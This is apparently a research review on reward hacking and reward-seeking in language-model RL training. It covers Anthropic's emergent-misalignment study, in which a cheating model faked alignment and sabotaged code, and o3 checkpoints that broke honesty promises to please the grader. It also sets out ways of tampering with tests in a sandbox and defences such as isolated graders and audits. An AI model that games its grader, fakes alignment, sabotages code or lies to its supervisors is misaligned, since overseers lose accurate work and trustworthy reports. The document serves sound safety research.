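In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat, using synthetic documents or prompts. They then trained it on some of the coding environments Anthropic uses to train its own models. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in situations unlike those tasks. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code, including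 code for the study itself.

Standard safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Three measures were effective:

- Preventing the cheating in the first place.
- Making the safety training more varied.
- Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting.

With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to wider misbehaviour. Højmark and colleagues explain that the prompt narrows the gap between what the developer asks for and what the grader rewards. They consider it a partial remedy and cite later work in which the model still generalized badly.

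The Anthropic team gave the model knowledge of how to cheat, so the study is better evidence of what can follow once a model cheats than of how often a model would start cheating unaided. The study also has no stateless counterpart, which leaves open whether a model that learned to exploit loose answer matching in mathematics would generalize just as badly.

### Siding with the grader

A model can also learn to seek reward without ever cheating. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. If the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that aims to do what the developer wants, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

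Their method separates the two by changing the model's beliefs. They train two copies of a model on different synthetic documents. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards completing tasks by any means and company leaders who value honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. Both copies then attempt the same task, in which the model has promised its supervisor to be honest and can finish only by breaking the promise. The difference between the copies' behaviour measures how far it follows the grader. They don't state the preferences in the prompt, which would be simpler, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognize a test.

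Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Its behavior changed because it believed that the grader valued honesty, even though its leadership now preferred a finished task.

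The same trend appeared in 14 coding evaluations where the disputed preferences were harmless, such as single or double quotation marks. Later checkpoints followed the grader's preference over that of users or developers more often, although the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. Behaviour changed little when the documents described a conflict between two authorities other than the grader. In a separate test, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

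The o3 result comes from one training run and may not hold for others. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports no such effect from the same kind of test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect, or the effect may depend on something particular to o3.

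### Whether variety favours reward-seeking

A model trained with reinforcement learning on many environments can learn a separate trick for each one. It can also learn one general strategy, which is to work out what the grader rewards and produce that.

A small calculation shows how variety could favour the general strategy. Divide a fixed amount of training, $C$, equally among $n$ environments, and let practice in one environment be worth a fraction $c$ of direct practice in another. The effective practice in each environment is then

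$$\frac{C}{n}\big(1+(n-1)c\big).$$

With 100 environments, a local trick with $c=0$ gets $0.01C$, and a general strategy with $c=0.5$ gets about $0.5C$. With a single environment, both would get $C$.

*Physics of RL*, a blog post, gives a fuller model of this competition. In each rollout, the language model either reasons about reward (reward-seeking) or doesn't (the local approach), and it can improve at both. The approach that gets more reward becomes more common, as in the gradient for cheating above. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts out better and the local approach improves slowly, or if it improves fast enough to catch up. In the simulations, adding environments let reward-seeking take over from a lower starting frequency when it had an average advantage and transferred between environments at least as well as local skills.

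The post describes some of its assumptions as unrealistic, including the assumption that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help the reward-seeking approach. Readers also pointed out that reasoning about the grader takes effort the model could spend on the task, and that skills such as arithmetic transfer widely without being reward-seeking. More variety should therefore strengthen useful general skills too.

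Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to replace such arguments with measurements. Its framework, trait selection decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Its developers, Van der Weij and colleagues, report that it held up in experiments on several training pipelines. The framework predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

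The o3 trend is consistent with that prediction but isn't a test of it, because later checkpoints had received more training of every kind, and Højmark and colleagues did not compare a narrow run with a varied one at equal compute. The prediction is also more about variety than state, so a hundred kinds of mathematics problem with a hundred different answer checkers might have the same effect. State could still add to the effect, because an agent can learn more from thinking about grading scripts when it finds them in its sandbox.

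### Protecting the grader

An isolated grader removes the most obvious way to cheat through state, which is to change the grading material before it is used. When the agent submits its work, the trainer copies it into a fresh container, adds the original tests and runs them. The reward becomes $V(w_T,g_0)$, where $w_T$ is the submitted work and $g_0$ is the original grading material. The agent never sees the tests or the expected results. The submitted code still runs during grading, so the container has to stop it from altering the tests or the test report.

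This is rarely possible in a live service because the verifier must read the same records that the agent edits. If the agent can't write to the saved copy or the action log from the calendar example, the trainer can use those instead, though such checks protect only what the designer thought to include.

Audits find faults that isolation doesn't fix, such as a test that passes for the wrong reason. RIVER's rubric can catch some of these, but its second filter can't, because it keeps any task that GPT-5.4 passed, even by exploiting the verifier. It would take little extra work to submit deliberately wrong solutions, and no solution at all, and discard any environment that rewards them.

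Someone also has to read successful rollouts during training. If 2% of them involve a particular cheat, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. The reading has to continue because a cheat that is too rare to find one week may be common the next. It also helps to track a second score that is never part of the reward. In the TermiGen run, a fault showed up on the other benchmarks but not in the training reward or on the similar tasks.

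These defences all make the reward more accurate, which should reduce cheating. They do less to reduce reward-seeking, because even an accurate grader gives full reward to a model that correctly predicts its judgments. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against a reward-seeking model's bad behaviour may only teach the model what graders reward in those situations. Their test can detect reward-seeking but doesn't remove it.

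### Separating state from access

None of these studies compares matched tasks with and without state. A clean comparison would be possible because access to the grader can be varied separately from state. For example, the model in MONA's first experiment wrote the tests that would later score its own code, and a model can also do this within a single response.

| | Grader out of reach | Grader within reach |
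|---|---|---|
| Single answer | An outside script checks the answer | The response contains both the answer and the tests that score it |
| Changing environment | A fresh container runs the original tests | The tests sit in the agent's sandbox |

Shen and colleagues' planning problems would suit this design because a solver can privately score every plan, independently of the visible grader. The gap between the reward and the solver's score would measure cheating. All four versions should start with the same honest success rate, since cheating is more likely on hard tasks with or without state. The stateless versions should use as many turns as the others, and the visible graders should all have the same planted flaw.

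If the gap widened only in the right-hand column, and by the same amount in both rows, access to the grader would be the cause, and isolating the grader would solve most of the problem. If the gap also widened with state when the grader was out of reach, agents would be cheating through side effects or misleading records, and developers would need better checks on the final state. To learn whether variety has the effect that van der Weij and colleagues predict, and whether state adds to it, researchers could repeat the experiment with few and many environments at the same total compute, then give each trained model the test for reward-seeking.
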